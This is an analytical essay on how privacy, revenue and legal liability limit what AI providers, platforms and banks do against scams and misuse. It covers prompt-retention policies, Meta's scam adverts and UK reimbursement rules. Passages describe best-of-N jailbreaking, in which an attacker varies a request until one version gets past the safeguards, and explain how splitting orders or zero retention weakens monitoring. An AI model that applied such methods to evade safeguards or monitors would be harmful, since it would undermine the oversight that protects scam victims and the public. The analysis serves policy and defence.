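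Seeing more customers would improve DNA screening much less than it improves spam filtering. A mailbox provider learns from millions of examples and complaints, while a DNA company has almost no real attacks to learn from and must rely mainly on a list of known dangers. An attacker could also split an order among several companies so that each sees only a harmless-looking fragment, just as a hacker can divide a task among several AI providers. And an AI design tool might suggest a sequence that works like a known toxin but looks too different to match the list.

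Besides DNA, an attacker would need other materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skills. If three independent checks each stopped 80% of attempts, only 0.8% would get past all of them. But the checks wouldn't be independent for someone who already works in a well-equipped laboratory, because the same job could explain the DNA order, the materials and the equipment.

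## Privacy, revenue and liability as limits on what operators do

To stop abuse that a model developer misses, email providers, platforms and banks must examine the activity they carry and act on what they find. Some have promised their customers not to examine it, and some lose money when they act against abuse.

### Encryption, rented servers and privacy law

WhatsApp's messages are end-to-end encrypted, so the company can't search them all for a known scam, even if a court orders it to. Such a search would be more useful for finding links and payment details, which scammers tend to reuse, than for finding wording, which AI can vary for every victim.

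Companies that rent out servers could often inspect more than they do. Clawdbytes, summarising an analysis by Norabble, says cloud providers deliberately obscure customers' activity to protect privacy. A hospital would not keep records on a rented server if the provider's staff browsed them. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on the same kind of server gets the same protection.

European data-protection law permits monitoring for fraud but limits it. A company needs a legal basis, may collect only the data that the purpose requires, and must delete the data when it no longer needs them. These rules rarely prevent an operator from running a spam filter, but they are a bigger obstacle to keeping everyone's records for years in case they later help to connect two accounts.

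### How long model providers keep prompts

Model providers can read prompts, but they delete most of them quickly. The table gives the terms for business customers. These terms come from OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and both companies' pages on zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts or replies.

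| Arrangement | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, zero retention | No prompts or replies, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Anthropic, default | Prompts and replies, for up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, older zero-retention agreements | Results of safety classifiers, but normally no prompts or replies |
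| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and replies for 30 days, unless the customer has a special arrangement |

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep data beyond the 30-day limit when the law requires it. Anthropic also does so when it needs the data to enforce its rules, and OpenAI does so when reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

The last row dates from 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker makes small changes to the same request until a version gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, 300 variations have a 95% chance of at least one success. A provider that retains no data must judge each attempt without knowing about the earlier ones.

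Keeping only classifier results solves part of this problem, because the provider can count the attempts it blocked. But if the classifier passed a request as harmless, nobody can reread the text when later evidence makes it look suspicious. Similarly, under the 30-day limit, an investigator who discovers a campaign in its eleventh week can usually read only the last month or so.

Some customers can't accept even 30 days of data retention. OpenAI said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that retention requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations or promises to the people they serve. It announced Private Safety Processing, in which software compares related requests without showing them to OpenAI's staff. The text stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the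 type and severity of a suspected problem. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a comparable option that sends the safety data to the customer's own storage.

These systems could preserve much of the ability to spot a suspicious sequence of requests, but they would leave investigators with much less evidence afterwards. OpenAI learned how Date Bait operated by reading the scammers' daily reports, and an alert marked "fraud, high severity" would not have shown the "kill" values. The loss is limited, though, because both companies approve customers before granting zero retention, so the main danger is probably a thief using an approved customer's key.

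### The case for these limits

Businesses send AI models medical records, legal advice and unpublished research. Anyone who breaks into a store of old prompts can read them, and courts can demand them. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case.

Software like Clio, which groups conversations by meaning, could find everyone asking how to organise a protest as easily as everyone writing spam. Anthropic says its staff can't read retained business conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags a conversation, and each access is recorded in a log the reviewers can't alter. These controls protect well against a curious employee, but they would not stop a government with a valid legal order.

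Monitoring also harms honest users whose work resembles abuse. Suppose a provider has ten million customers, including 1,000 attackers and 20,000 security professionals. Its detector flags 90% of the attackers, 5% of the professionals and no one else. It would then flag 900 attackers and 1,000 professionals. More than half the flagged accounts would belong to the professionals, even though the false positive rate across all honest customers would be only 0.01%.

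Trusted-access programmes can reduce these mistakes, but students and independent researchers may find it harder than employees of large companies to prove a legitimate purpose. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI can't check the text behind an alarm unless the customer shares its own records, which it can do to appeal.

### Meta's scam advertisements

Privacy limits operators much less with scam adverts, because a platform can read them before it shows them. In November 2025 Reuters described internal Meta documents in an article reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's staff had projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of the company's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. They also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, which earned Meta about $7 billion a year.

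Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view and called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts. He declined to provide a corrected figure, but said Meta had cut user reports of scam adverts by 58% in 18 months and had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

Much of the fraud came from advertisers that Meta's systems had flagged. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more for ads. Stone said the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and advertising revenue fell slightly.

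A high threshold protects honest businesses, but the best threshold for an operator depends on what each kind of mistake costs it. Let *C* be the operator's loss from banning an honest advertiser, and *H* its loss from leaving a fraudulent one in place. A ban is worthwhile for the operator when the probability of fraud is above

*C / (C + H)*

A 95% threshold for banning an account makes sense if a wrongful ban costs the operator 19 times as much as a missed scammer, say $1,900 against $100. Victims' losses count only if the operator has to repay them. If it had to repay victims $1,800, a missed scammer would cost it $1,900 and the threshold would fall to 50%. Any revenue the operator earns from the scammer lowers that cost and raises the threshold.

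The documents contain other signs that revenue affected enforcement. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Stone said this was not a hard limit. Another document put Meta's revenue from the scam adverts with the highest legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months, so $135 million would have been about 4% of that.

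Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers is the best evidence that effort was the constraint. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned adverts from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Even so, Meta's results on the same platforms varied widely within a year.

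Meta also considered checking every advertiser's identity. Its staff estimated that this would cost about $2 billion, and that Meta could also lose up to 4.8% of its total revenue because it would have to block some advertisers. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that loss would be up to $7.9 billion. Stone said that identity checks are "not a silver bullet" and work best alongside other measures.

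Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. Meta's staff worked out that the fines would exceed the company's profits there, and Meta complied. Taiwan's government says investment scam adverts fell by 96% over a year in which it also introduced its own scanning system and a reporting portal. But when Meta blocked an advert in Taiwan, its system showed the advert more often in other countries, and staff acknowledged in an internal document that the harm would move there too.

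### Regulators and courts

Santa Clara County in California sued Meta over scam adverts in May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Sued by California County Over 'Scam' Advertisements*, 2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to bring such a suit. Meta called Rhode Island's suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam adverts in the past year (Horwitz and Paul, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, 2026).

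On 3 December, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says Meta failed to take adequate measures against fake accounts that posted large numbers of scam adverts. The Commission suggests remedies such as verifying advertisers and exchanging warnings with banks. Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejects the findings.

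If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Based on 2024 revenue, the maximum would be $9.9 billion, more than a year's income from the higher-risk scam adverts. Meta had anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, according to its documents.

Victims who sue in the United States face Section 230, a law that broadly protects online companies from liability for what other people post. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) compares two rulings that one judge made on the same day in March 2026 about stock scams advertised on Facebook. The judge let one case continue because Meta's AI tools had allegedly written part of the adverts, and dismissed the other because Meta had only helped to spread them. In June the judge dismissed the first case as well, because federal securities law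 barred the claims.

Some plaintiffs have argued instead that Meta broke its own terms of service. MediaPost's *Judge Largely Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scam Ads* reports that a judge allowed such claims to proceed. The outcome of government suits is also uncertain. Goldman told American Banker that Section 230 could still protect Meta in Santa Clara County's suit.

### Rules that make operators pay

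A more direct way to change an operator's incentives is to make it pay victims. The table compares five approaches.

| Rules | Who pays | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Card chargebacks | Usually the shop for online fraud, or the card issuer if the buyer passed an authentication check | Customers can dispute purchases they really made |
| UK, from October 2024 | The sending and receiving banks, half each, up to £85,000 per claim | Excludes international payments and payments to crypto exchanges |
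| Singapore, from December 2024 | The bank, then the telecoms company, if it failed in specified duties | Covers certain phishing scams, not payments the victim authorised |
| Australia, framework law of 2025 | Banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms that break their duties | No automatic refund |
| EU, political agreement of November 2025 | The bank, if the scammer impersonated it; a platform may have to repay the bank if it ignored a warning about the scam | Covers only some authorised payments |

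The British rule is unusual because a bank may have to pay even if it did nothing wrong. It therefore rewards banks for preventing fraud by any method, rather than for completing a list of duties. But banks can't remove fraudulent adverts, and more than half of British cases begin on online platforms. The Australian and EU approaches put some of the cost on platforms. Meta's staff estimated that liability for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3 billion, nearly as much as their highest estimate of the cost of verifying all its advertisers.

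### What the British rule achieved

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's payments regulator commissioned, covers the rule's first year. The value of authorised fraud sent through Faster Payments, Britain's main instant-transfer system, was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower than in 2023.

The rule applied to every bank at once, so Frontier Economics had no control group. It infers that the rule contributed to the fall in fraud, partly because fraud fell most at the firms with the highest earlier rates. That fits the theory, but unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own. The change in incentives for receiving banks is more persuasive. Before the rule, they generally paid nothing when a customer's account received stolen money, and now they owe half. Banks told the evaluators that the rule was an important reason for improving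 their controls.

Victims also recovered more, with banks reimbursing 65% of losses, up from 54%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a higher figure, 88% for the 18 months to March 2026, because it leaves out payments that the rule doesn't cover. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for customer carelessness. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026) reports the regulator's view that there is no evidence that guaranteed refunds made customers significantly more careless, which critics had feared. Only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, so it could hardly have changed how most people behaved.

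The savings were modest once Frontier Economics counted the costs.

| Item | Effect per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in fraud covered by the rule | +£73 million |
| Banks' extra spending on prevention and administration | −£44 million to −£56 million |
| Expected fall in scams not yet reported | +£18 million |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused it | −£39 million |
| Total | −£4 million to +£8 million |

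Frontier Economics thinks the true benefit is higher, because AI and the growth of online payments would probably have increased fraud without the rule. That is plausible, but nobody knows how large the increase would have been.

It is also unclear whether the fall has lasted. UK Finance reported a 22% rise in authorised fraud losses in the first half of 2026. It dates a scam by when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it by when the payment was made, so some of the rise may come from old investment scams. But Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) reports that reimbursements under the rule reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest so far. Those figures exclude payments made before October 2024, so at least some of the increase comes from newer fraud.

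### An equivalent for model providers

A bank knows how much its customer sent and which bank received it, but a model provider usually doesn't know how much a victim lost or how much its model contributed to the loss. Parts of the Date Bait scam also ran through an advertising platform, Telegram and payment companies. If the scammers had used an open-weight model on their own computer, no model provider could have been held liable for failing to stop them.

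Full liability could also make providers far too cautious. Suppose an honest customer is worth $100 to a provider, and one scammer's account contributes to $1 million of losses. If the provider had to pay just 1% of those losses, *H* would be $10,000 and the threshold for a ban would fall to about 1%. The provider would save money by banning a group of 100 accounts even if 99 belonged to honest people. Security researchers and people who write in the same languages as known scammers would be among the most likely to be banned wrongly.

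Holding providers liable only for abuse they knew about would be less strict, but it would give them a reason not to look for it. Zero retention could then serve as a legal defence as well as a privacy measure. Meta made a similar argument in the Facebook case, saying that software, not people, reviewed the adverts. The judge replied that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not claim ignorance because of it. Goldman criticises the ruling for passing too quickly over the question of when a company "knows" what its software has processed.

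Singapore may have a better approach, which makes companies pay if they neglect specific duties. Under similar rules, a model provider might have to cancel a stolen key within a day of a credible report, or verify the identity of any customer who sends unusually large numbers of requests. It is easier to check whether a provider met these duties than to judge whether it should have recognised one translation as part of a romance scam.

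The duties already in force are much narrower. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find, but does not require them to search for it. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and a California law has required large developers to report certain critical safety incidents since January 2026. Both laws mainly address severe harm, and neither creates a general duty to look for ordinary scams.

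### Why providers publish threat reports

Most of what the public knows about misuse of AI models therefore comes from reports that providers choose to publish. These reports warn other defenders and make the provider look vigilant. They can also serve its commercial interests, as when Anthropic accuses competitors of copying its models. But a report exposes failed safeguards, and could give a victim's lawyers evidence that the company knew about the abuse.

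Requiring comparable figures from every provider would make selective reporting harder, though it might not change much else. Britain began publishing fraud figures for its 14 largest banking groups in October 2023. Frontier Economics found that banks used the figures to compare themselves with rivals, but found limited evidence that publication directly changed how banks prevented fraud or reimbursed victims.

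Companies can also focus on improving whatever outsiders measure. Reuters reported that Meta's staff in Japan identified the searches people used to find scam adverts in its public library, ran them repeatedly and deleted the scams that appeared. Stone said this wasn't misleading, because the adverts disappeared from Meta's platforms as well. But scam adverts that those searches didn't find could keep running. Similarly, a model provider that had to publish how many accounts it banned could raise the number by repeatedly banning one reseller's disposable accounts.
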